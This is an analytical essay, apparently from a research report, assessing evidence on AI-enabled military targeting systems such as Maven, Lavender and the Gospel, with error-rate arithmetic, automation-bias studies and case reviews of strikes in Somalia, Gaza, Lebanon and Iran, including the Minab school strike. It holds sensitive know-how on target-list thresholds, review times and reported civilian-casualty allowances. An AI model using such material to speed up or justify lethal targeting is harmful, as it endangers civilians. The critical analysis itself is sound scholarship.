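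The comparison is between a small cell in an exercise and a large one in a war, where targets, unlike those in practice, can swap phones or hide in apartment blocks. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise, but did not run its own test. The small cell is said to have matched the "performance" of the large one, but the comparison doesn't include how many targets each handled or how many they got wrong.

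The headcounts are also hard to compare. The 2,000 are staff from whom the 2003 cell "benefitted". The 20 are only the people in the corps's own cell, although at least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped build and adjust its software. Satellite links and computer networks also improved a great deal in those twenty years. A better test would give the same cell the same targets with and without the software.

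Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people split those decisions equally, with only one person looking at each target, they would have 72 seconds for each decision.

More recent claims concern large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before these models were added and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS attributes a claim of a fivefold increase to an anonymous official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran, so if the 5,000 figure is right, processing speed did not limit the number of strikes.

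### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has published more detailed figures from DASH, a series of experiments in 2025 that compared software with military staff on planning problems.

| Experiment | Staff | Software | Workable plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Roughly equal |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48% for staff, 97% for the best tool |

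Breaking Defense (2025) calculates that the software in DASH-2 was about 400 times faster per plan, but adds that some of its plans would not have worked. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* notes that the general who briefed reporters was more measured than the official press release. The Department of War says that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. It also says that 70 percent of the recommendations were valid in one case, and that one adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. If a planner needed a minute to check each solution, reviewing one hour of a tool's output would take more than 100 hours.

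The DASH-3 result looks much better, since the best tool was faster than the human staff and right twice as often, at 97 percent against 48 percent. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives these official figures, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds the caveats. The figures compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the briefing data beforehand. The organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. None of the tools was ready for use.

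The result is still real. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing, and people under pressure forgot parts of it that the best tools retained. But DASH tested planning, which starts after someone has chosen the target, so a plan to bomb the wrong house could count as valid.

### How often Maven was right

Most public figures on detection come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote *Project Maven* (2026). She says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), that the first algorithms in Somalia assessed each video frame separately, so their markings flickered on and off. They also picked up everything, and analysts soon stopped using them. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports, citing the book, that more than half of the software's detections were wrong even after operators began to find it helpful.

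The models' success also depended on where they were used. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, says that models had a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan but only 30 percent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle rather than dusty ground. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms had trouble with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how the Americans had companies retrain the algorithms overnight.

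In a 2024 Bloomberg article, Manson reported that analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time, and Maven about 60 percent.

These figures are out of date. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises, and computer vision in general certainly has. The older figures are also ambiguous. A 70 percent success rate could mean that the software found 70 percent of the people in view, or that 70 percent of the things it marked were people. The Somalia figure is the second kind, which is the kind that matters to people the software marks.

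### Official testing in 2025 and 2026

Neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli military appears to have published an error rate for the targeting systems it used in 2025 or 2026. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. This doesn't rule out an improvement, because the military could have unpublished test results that show one.

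Outsiders may learn even less in future. According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, two members of Congress asked the defense secretary to justify steep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office and his decision to classify weapons reports that the office used to publish. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that a new Pentagon board can waive testing requirements that are not set by law. The Pentagon also wants to adopt the newest models within 30 days of their release. It missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. A presidential memorandum in June called for AI that is reliable and controllable, but did not name an office to check this.

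Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old rules deserved to be dropped, and they do not oppose military AI. They worry that soldiers will stop using a system if nobody has identified how it fails.

AI targeting systems are hard to test partly because the methods are still emerging, as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges. The newest systems are AI agents, which choose their own sources and tools and remember earlier work. The Pentagon announced one called Agent Network in June 2026 and promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and found that they assume the system stays the same and testers can define the range of its possible behaviour. After accumulating a month of memories, an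 agent may behave differently from when it passed the test, even if nobody has updated it. The paper concludes that testers can still support narrow claims about a defined mission for a limited time, but not a general claim that the system works.

### Searching a population for members

In the earlier example of screening a million adults, only 27 percent of the people flagged were members. A more favourable illustration assumes a population of 500,000 adult men, of whom 20,000 are members, which raises the base rate from 2 percent to 4. It also lowers the share of non-members wrongly flagged from 5 percent to 2. A system that finds 90 percent of the members would then flag 18,000 members and 9,600 other men. Its identification precision would be 18,000 out of 27,600, or 65 percent.

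Both error rates depend on the threshold score that officers choose. The table adds a stricter and a looser threshold, again with invented figures.

| Threshold | Members flagged | Others flagged | Identification precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12,000 (60%) | 960 (0.2%) | 93% |
| Middle | 18,000 (90%) | 9,600 (2%) | 65% |
| Loose | 19,000 (95%) | 24,000 (5%) | 44% |

Moving the threshold from middle to loose adds 15,400 names, of which only 1,000 belong to members. The software works as well as before, but the people who most resemble members were already on the list, so the added names belong to people who resemble them only slightly. A commander who demands more names will therefore get names that are less likely to belong to members, unless he also gets better data.

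Accuracy is an unhelpful measure here. A system that flagged nobody would be right about 480,000 of the 500,000 men, making it 96 percent accurate.

### Lavender's 90 percent

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) is an investigation for the Israeli–Palestinian magazine +972, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. His sources said that about two weeks into the war in Gaza, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of the Lavender system's selections and found that it had identified people's affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90 percent of cases. They said the army then approved its wide use. The IDF denies that Lavender is a list of confirmed operatives.

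If staff drew the sample from people whom Lavender had flagged, the 90 percent figure is the system's precision, the share of flagged people it identified correctly. That figure already reflects how rare members are in the population, so critics who adjust it for their rarity count the same problem twice. Abraham reports that Lavender flagged as many as 37,000 people, so at 90 percent precision about 3,700 of them were wrongly flagged. A sample of 300 would give a margin of error of about three and a half percentage points, or a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly flagged.

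This holds only for the threshold in use when staff did the check. Abraham's sources say the army changed the threshold over time, and a lower threshold would probably have reduced precision.

The staff presumably checked the names against the army's own intelligence, which is also where Lavender's data came from. Both might wrongly identify a man as a militant because he has taken over his dead brother's phone. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* reports a similar standard for the Gospel, where the IDF's stated goal is a "complete match" between the recommendations of the machine and a human analyst. That measures only whether the two agree. If the analyst is wrong about one building in ten and the machine has learned to copy him, they will match completely and be wrong about the same buildings.

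"Affiliation" is also a loose term. One source told Abraham that the developers had counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives in the training data. If a fifth of the people whom staff confirmed had jobs of that kind, precision for fighters would be 72 percent, even with no mistakes in the check.

### Learning from seven couriers

A model also needs examples to learn from. One image-recognition algorithm needed around 10,000 labelled pictures, according to the review of Manson's book. A government can collect that many pictures of trucks, but none has files on 10,000 known al-Qaeda couriers.

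US National Security Agency slides from 2012, which The Intercept published in 2015, describe SKYNET, a program that looked for couriers in the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan. The agency had seven known couriers. Analysts trained a model on six of them and tested whether it could find the seventh. At a setting that caught half the couriers, one version wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of everyone else, or about 99,000 people. A later version cut this to 0.008 percent, or about 4,400.

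With seven known couriers in the test, detecting one more or one fewer changes the measured success rate by 14 percentage points. These couriers may also be unusual, since they are the ones the agency had managed to find. The person with the highest score was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His job included travelling to interview militants, so his phone activity resembled a courier's. The slides do not show that the United States attacked anyone because of a score.

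### People who take the machine's advice

In principle, human review can correct a list like the one with 65 percent precision. If reviewers rejected 80 percent of the wrong names and mistakenly rejected 10 percent of the right ones, precision would rise to 89 percent. If they rejected only 10 percent of the wrong names and none of the right ones, it would rise to 68 percent. Which outcome is more realistic depends on how strong the reviewers' automation bias is.

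In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then gave them advice from a human analyst or an algorithm and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators more likely to over-rely on AI. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

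Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing the decision to use force in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments, 558 people saw images briefly, judged whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The researchers had warned participants that the robot could be wrong, but they usually reversed their judgement when it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected by chance. The participants weren't soldiers either, and they saw the images so briefly that some doubt was reasonable.

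The political scientist and Army officer Paul Lushenko has surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2023), for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he describes a "trust paradox", in which officers support adopting AI-enabled weapons that they do not trust. His surveys measure attitudes to hypothetical systems. An officer who reports distrust in a survey may still approve a target nomination after reviewing many others on a long shift.

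The evidence on professionals is better in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. Experience helped considerably, but the accuracy of the most experienced still fell from 82 percent with correct suggestions to 46 percent with wrong ones.

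### What reviewers need

A reviewer can catch an error if he has information that the system lacks, but a reviewer who receives only a name and a score has nothing to check them against. Probasco recounts that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. They could see the weather and knew what the algorithm's output normally looked like.

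RUSI says the Gospel reportedly does not show why it made a selection. An analyst who wants to check one then has to gather the evidence himself, the work the software was meant to save. RUSI expects commanders to want several such checks before a strike, and says these would use up some of the time gained. Spending 20 seconds on each of the 27,600 names in the illustrative list would take one person 153 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 100 analysts about seven working weeks.

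One of Abraham's sources said that checking a Lavender target took twenty seconds, mostly to make sure that the target was a man. That check would remove no one from the illustrative list, because everyone on it is a man. Kraus quotes an American officer who described his approvals of Maven's suggestions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." This may have been sensible if he was confirming tanks in an open field.

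A high success rate makes the problem worse, because if nine nominations in ten are right, a reviewer who accepts them all is also right nine times in ten and may never hear about the tenth. Manson told Hendrix that, by the Maven developers' own account, people had been present at six points in the process and computers were replacing them at three. A person still makes the final decision, but fewer people have looked at the evidence beforehand. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

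### Software as a second pair of eyes

The same tools can help people find mistakes. During a live American raid, an early Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. In Afghanistan, before Maven existed, Palantir's software combined scattered records and showed that American forces had raided the same location at least 20 times, which no single unit was likely to notice.

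One member of the Maven team wrote that using AI to analyze drone video would have saved the ten civilians an American strike killed in Kabul in 2021. AI might have saved them if it had detected something the crew missed. But the main error was mistaking an aid worker for a militant, and software that drew a box around his car would not have corrected that.

The best evidence again comes from breast screening. Lång and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of reading scans in a Swedish trial of 80,000 women. In the usual method, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI-supported method, most scans went to one radiologist and those the software rated riskiest went to two. Radiologists detected 244 cancers in the AI-supported group and 203 in the other, and the AI-supported group required 44 percent less reading work. The software helped direct attention to difficult cases, and a biopsy later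 showed who was right. Target reviewers could organise their work in the same way, but they seldom get comparable confirmation of their judgements.

How much the software helps depends on how analysts use it, as Manson's older figures for Maven illustrate. Suppose that analysts find 84 percent of the objects in an image and the software finds 60 percent, and that the software is as likely to find an object the analysts missed as any other. If the analysts search the image themselves and then check what the software has marked, the software finds 60 percent of the 16 percent they missed, which raises the total to about 94 percent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a well-hidden vehicle is hard for both to find. If analysts in a hurry look only at what the software has marked, they find at most 60 percent, less than they would without it.

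## AI-supported strikes in Somalia, Syria, Gaza, Lebanon and Iran

Five campaigns since 2017 offer some evidence of what happens to an armed group when a force uses AI against it, which practice ranges and laboratory experiments cannot show. Nobody designed these campaigns as tests, however. In most of them, the software arrived along with looser orders, more aircraft or a bigger war, and the armed forces rarely disclose which strikes it supported.

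### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's computer-vision models reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase that American special forces used, in December 2017. The United States had already spent more than a decade fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist group that controls much of rural southern Somalia. Developers trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. Shabibi recounts that Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

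Airwars has recorded alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
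| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths comes from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the additional strikes and 19 reflect more deaths per strike. Even those 19 depend partly on the number of strikes, because the higher rate would have added only eight deaths if there had still been 64 strikes.

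The higher rate may also be due to chance. If "1 in 7" means nine of the 64 strikes and "more than 1 in 5" means 31 of the 153, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about a quarter of the time. Deaths per strike vary even more, because one missile that hits a full house can account for much of the total. The death counts are also uncertain. Common Dreams cites an Airwars minimum of 92 civilians killed in Somalia since 2007, fewer than the 104 in these four years alone.

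Maven is meant to find more targets, so one would expect more strikes if it worked. But shortly before it arrived, the Trump administration had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". It also loosened Obama's near-certainty rule there and let lower levels of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. These changes would tend to raise the number of strikes, and probably the deaths per strike, even if analysts had kept watching the video without Maven. The declaration came at the end of March 2017, so the looser rules also cover about the last eight months of the "before" period, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

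Later years suggest that policy affects the number of strikes more than software does. According to Common Dreams, the United States carried out 48 strikes in Somalia in eight years under Obama, 63 in 2019 alone under Trump, and 51 in four years under Biden. Strikes became much rarer under Biden even though the Pentagon kept Maven and the models were improving. They rose again when Trump returned. *Trump Is Already Outpacing His First-Term Record Number of Airstrikes on Somalia* (Osman, 2026) reports that by July the campaign was running ahead of the earlier record.

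Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but that doesn't explain why deaths per strike didn't fall. Google was the project's first big technology partner and didn't withdraw until 2018, so the early results may not reflect Palantir's work much. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed, and that establishing AI's role is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used it. The figures contradict the simple claim that civilian deaths fall when a military adopts AI, but they don't rule out that Maven made strikes safer than they would otherwise have been under the looser rules.

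There is no clear sign that the faster campaign weakened al-Shabaab. PRI (2019) reports that strikes almost tripled from 2017, but that nine explosions in Mogadishu killed more than 40 people in one week of March 2019. That September the group attacked Baledogle itself with a car bomb. The Intercept (2019) quotes an official claim that 110 strikes had killed 800 militants, which an Amnesty International director called implausible because it included no civilians. Even if the claim were right, 800 deaths would be 7 to 16 percent of the group, which American and UN estimates in the early 2020s put at 5,000 to 12,000 fighters. A group can replace that many people over a couple of years. In 2025 al-Shabaab retook towns in central Somalia that it had lost to the army and clan militias.

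It might have done better still without the strikes. The Islamic State's much smaller Somali branch is a possible contrast, because the regional government of Puntland sent ground troops against it in 2025 with American air support. New America's *Half a Year Without a Strike on ISIS-Somalia?* notes that US Africa Command then went six months without declaring a strike on the branch. The pause could mean the branch was nearly beaten, or that the US had moved its drones elsewhere.

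### Two uses of Maven in and around Syria

Nobody outside the military can say which strikes in Somalia involved AI. The software's role is fairly clear in one case, the 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi reports that most of the surveillance was trained on al-Baghdadi's compound when Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed. Helicopters attacked the vehicle, killing two men. The survivor, who lost his right arm, says all three were farm labourers.

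The counterfactual here is unusually simple. Without the detection, the ground commander would probably not have known about the vehicle, and it would have driven on. If it had been carrying fighters to help al-Baghdadi, the detection might have saved American lives, and a commander with soldiers on the ground had good reason to worry about that. He needed to know who was inside, which a model trained to recognise vehicles can't determine, and he had very little time to find out another way.

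So Maven can be credited with the detection and with making the attack possible, but people decided that the vehicle was hostile. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated the case, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, so earlier investigators had no reason to ask about it. AI does not appear to have found al-Baghdadi himself. Kurdish commanders said they had an informant close to him.

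Central Command used Maven on a larger scale in February 2024, against Iranian-backed militias that had attacked American troops in Iraq and Syria more than 160 times since October 2023. American aircraft hit more than 85 targets on 2 February. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find those targets. Attacks on American troops almost stopped within days.

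Most datasets would count this as a success for AI-enabled targeting, even though Kataib Hezbollah, one of the strongest of the militias, had announced on 30 January, three days before the strikes, that it was suspending its attacks. Fear of American retaliation may well have persuaded the group, since two days before the announcement a militia drone had killed three American soldiers in Jordan and President Biden had promised to respond. The way analysts later chose the targets can have had little effect on the group's decision.

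### Gaza

Israel has used AI-enabled targeting against armed groups on a much larger scale. *Iron Swords*, a study for the French think tank Ifri (Férey and Néron-Bancel, 2025), describes air power and targeting as central to the Israeli approach, and says it relies on three tools called the Gospel, Where's Daddy? and Lavender.

Both the Israeli military and its critics say the Gospel speeds up the search for targets. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the military until January 2023, said later that year that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 war, he said, the machine produced 100 a day, and Israel attacked half of them. Yuval Abraham's 2023 investigation for +972, which Férey and Néron-Bancel cite, gives totals for four campaigns.

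| Campaign in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | About 190 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | About 1,500 | 11 | About 140 |
| 2023, first five weeks | About 15,000 | 35 | About 430 |

In 2021, when the Israeli military says it first used one of these tools in operations, it struck fewer targets a day than it had in 2012 without them. The daily number jumped in 2023, after Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and the government ordered the group's destruction. That order determined the pace of the strikes, but AI probably allowed the military to sustain it, because a force that found 50 targets a year would soon have had few left to strike.

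The two accounts of Lavender differ most over what happened between the system naming a person and the army bombing them. The army says that analysts examine each target independently and weigh the expected harm to civilians. The six intelligence officers who spoke to Abraham in 2024 said that staff often treated the system's output as if it were a human decision. According to them, Where's Daddy? tracked the people on the list and sent an alert when they entered their family homes, which the army found easier to bomb than a military position. They said that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior operative, and on several occasions more than 100 for a commander. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a lower maximum of 15 for a high-level operative.

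If the officers are right, much of the danger to civilians had nothing to do with misidentification. Even if everyone the software identified as a fighter was one, strikes on homes under a rule that allows 15 bystanders to die with a junior fighter could still kill a very large number of civilians.

Some errors came from the data. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that an Israeli intelligence officer had found a spreadsheet attached to several people's files as evidence against them. The spreadsheet, titled "finals" in Arabic, listed about a thousand students taking an exam. He caught the mistake because he could read Arabic and took the time to open the spreadsheet, which a twenty-second review might not have allowed.

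The best-documented case of AI helping to find a particular leader is that of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander in northern Gaza. Sheera Frenkel and Natan Odenheimer reported in The New York Times in April 2025 that Israeli officers could not locate him until they used a new AI tool for analysing phone calls, which gave an approximate position. Israel bombed the area on 31 October 2023 and killed him. Airwars counted more than 125 civilian deaths. The AI tool does seem to have made the strike on Biari possible. Its imprecision may help explain the other deaths, since a rough location is a reason to use more or larger bombs.

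The deaths of better-known Hamas leaders have a weaker link to AI, or none. Ismail Haniyeh, the group's political leader, died in July 2024 in a guesthouse in Tehran, where Israeli agents had reportedly hidden a bomb. Israeli aircraft killed Mohammed Deif, its military commander, the same month, but Israel has not said how it found him. Yahya Sinwar, who planned the attack of October 2023, evaded all of Israel's systems for a year before an infantry patrol ran into him by chance in Rafah.

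Hamas survived the loss of most of its senior commanders and many thousands of fighters. In January 2025 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that by American estimates Hamas had recruited almost as many militants as it had lost. He didn't publish the basis for this, and new recruits are surely less capable than the men they replaced. Still, this outcome is close to what Gutfraind's model predicts for a group that keeps its pool of foot soldiers. When a ceasefire took hold in October 2025, Hamas sent armed men to police the areas that Israeli troops had left. The ceasefire plan required Hamas to disarm, but it had not done so by the end of that year.

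Férey and Néron-Bancel judge the first year of the war only by military criteria. They find that Israel showed great tactical agility, but that it failed to understand Hamas, had limited endurance and seriously damaged its international standing. They also think that confidence in its technology had given the army a false sense of security before October 2023, when nearly 3,800 Hamas fighters broke through the border at more than sixty points. By then, Israel had been using AI to list targets in Gaza for two years. The tools were not built to warn of an attack, and a long list of Hamas's buildings evidently did not reveal the group's intentions.

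Anyone defending the Gospel and Lavender has to argue that Israel would have done worse without them. That may be true of the air campaign alone, since it would have run short of targets. It is hard to say whether Hamas would have been stronger in 2025 without the two systems, because the army also sent in tens of thousands of ground troops, and a slower air campaign might have left fewer bereaved families for Hamas to recruit from.

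### Hezbollah after September 2024

Lebanon is a better example for supporters of rapid decapitation. Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Shiite movement, began firing rockets at Israel in October 2023 and said it would stop only when the war in Gaza did. On 17 September 2024, thousands of its members' pagers exploded, and its walkie-talkies exploded the next day. On 20 September Israel killed the head of its elite force and other commanders. On 23 September Israeli aircraft hit about 1,600 targets, and on 27 September they killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led the group for 32 years. His expected successor, Hashem Safieddine, died six days later.

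Hezbollah is over forty years old and has a bureaucracy, social services and a large following. Jordan would expect it to survive such losses, and Price's formula would predict no effect. It did survive, naming a new leader within five weeks of Nasrallah's death and firing about 250 rockets in a single day in late November. But three days later it accepted a ceasefire while the war in Gaza continued, which it had refused to do for a year. The campaign therefore failed to destroy Hezbollah but achieved what Israel wanted from the group at the time. The speed of the losses was probably a large part of the reason, because a group can't replace a leader within a month if his deputies die in the same fortnight.

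AI's contribution is harder to determine. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israel had files on just under 200 Hezbollah targets when they went to war in 2006, and tens of thousands by September 2024. Human agents told the Israelis about hideouts, and eavesdroppers spent years listening to the group's commanders. Israel had sold Hezbollah the booby-trapped pagers through a front company. Software probably helped to keep the files up to date and match one source with another, and the senior officer quoted by ynet says that strikes on such a scale in Lebanon would have been impossible without it. But Israel's main advantage was eighteen years of preparation, and most of the rapid action in September 2024 carried out existing plans.

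Killing leaders was also only part of the campaign. The pagers wounded thousands of members and made the rest afraid to communicate, and Israeli ground forces entered southern Lebanon on 1 October. Crediting the ceasefire to decapitation alone, or to AI, would leave out the effects of the pagers and the ground invasion.

The effect was less lasting than it first seemed. Israel kept striking Hezbollah during the ceasefire, and in November 2025 killed its chief of staff, Haytham Ali Tabatabai, who was helping to rebuild the group. In March 2026, after the war with Iran began, Hezbollah started firing at Israel again. More than a year with almost no fire from Lebanon was a considerable gain for the people of northern Israel, and a better result than one would expect from the drone studies, but Hezbollah still had the means to resume its attacks.

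### Iran in 2026

American forces used AI-enabled targeting on a larger scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, than ever before. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven. The first day's attacks also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. If that is right, there are hardly any strikes without AI to compare them with.

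The pace of strikes then slowed. Around 10 March, Central Command said it had struck about 5,500 targets. Together with the official total of 13,000 in 38 days, this implies about 1,000 targets on the first day, roughly 450 a day over the next ten, and under 300 a day after that. In July, Admiral Cooper told the White House that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report cited by O'Connor. The decline does not reflect badly on the software, since a force naturally starts with the list it has prepared and also runs down its stock of missiles, but finding targets faster also uses up the useful ones sooner.

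It is not publicly known how much AI helped to find Iran's leaders. The official claims are about strikes in general, and O'Connor lists the strike that killed Khamenei among those Maven supported but does not describe what Maven did. A head of state is also easier to find than a bomb-maker in hiding, because he has an office, a staff and meetings to attend.

That is one of several reasons why strikes on a state test AI-enabled targeting differently from strikes on a terrorist group. Detection and identification are easier against a state because many of its targets are recognisable from the air and nearly everyone on a military base is a member of the armed forces. That high base rate makes false matches rarer than in a search of a whole city. Decapitation should be harder, because a state has a legal procedure for replacing its leader, an army it can pay and conscripts who have to come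 when called. Under Jordan's theory of organizational resilience, a state would be more resilient than any armed group.

Khamenei's son replaced him, and nine months later Iran was still striking American positions in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Although the war is weak evidence about what AI could do to a group of four hundred people, it is stronger evidence that an early fall in attacks, such as the 83 and 90 percent falls that the Joint Chiefs' chairman announced in March, is a poor guide to how a campaign will end.

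### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to a UN fact-finding mission. The mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and said there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media gave a higher toll. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by late November, so most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials, who differ on who or what was to blame.

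Everyone agrees that the data were wrong. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's parallel army. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. A playground appears on Google Earth from 2017. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN story carried by KSL, reports that Central Command produced the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst had noted the change in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder.

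Similar mistakes happened long before AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases meant to protect embassies still listed the Chinese embassy at its old address.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blames the analysts. His sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, said the base was a deliberate target, probably from a list Central Command had built over decades. Reviewers would have checked it again in the day or two before the strike, and if anything looked odd, they could have requested a computer-vision check that compares old and new images pixel by pixel. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to miss the school, since even a scan of Iranian business listings found it.

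Later reports support part of this. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), relaying CNN, says that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes, but its findings never reached the database. The Pentagon's target-development platform also carried warnings that the information was old and needed checking. According to the CNN report carried by KEYT, senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

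Albergotti's claim in March that the speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong" now looks premature. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources were involved in the internal review. They said Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, because military records still labelled it a Guard facility. Some staff at Central Command had trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut, did not assess the site.

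These accounts are more compatible than the dispute over them suggests. An old record was wrong, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and people who had been warned about old records approved it anyway. David Petraeus, the retired general, said that a person made the final call. He is probably right, but that settles little, because a person makes the final call in every system of this kind. It matters more that commanders seem to have saved time both by trusting the software's proposed targets and by overriding its warnings.

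The missiles that hit the school in Minab went where people had sent them, so better image recognition in the weapons would not have saved it. Some criticism of the technology misses this. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who sees in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Weapons that pick out their own targets do often confuse one object with another, but that is not what happened at Minab.

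Without AI, the school could easily still have been on the target list, because staff building it by hand would have started from the same wrong record. They would also have needed hours for work that Maven did in minutes, and would probably have had a shorter list for the first day. Hitting bases quickly had some value because the people in them could scatter. But a naval base can't move, and saving time on this one was far less useful than having an analyst spend that time looking the place up.

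## Casualty counts and missing records under secrecy

The comparison of Somalia before and after Maven relied on Airwars' count of the dead, which is far higher than the US military's. In December 2025, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimated that American forces had killed 91 to 167 civilians there since 2007, while the military had confirmed five. The two counts use different evidence and different rules about whom to include.

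### How officials count

The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* describes how US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs the military's strikes in Somalia, assesses reports that a strike harmed civilians. Staff first look for an American operation that matches the place and date, and can drop the report if they find none. If they find a match, people who had no direct part in the strike review video, intelligence and outside information to decide whether the strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians. They don't count anyone who had lost civilian protection by joining the fighting.

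Officials have drone footage and intelligence that outsiders lack, but they rarely speak to witnesses. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* cites a study of 228 American investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Investigators visited the site in 16 percent of them and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 percent. The same researchers found that AFRICOM evaluated 37 reports from Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any witnesses. Its spokesman replied that the command could not reach al-Shabaab's strongholds and had other ways to assess the reports.

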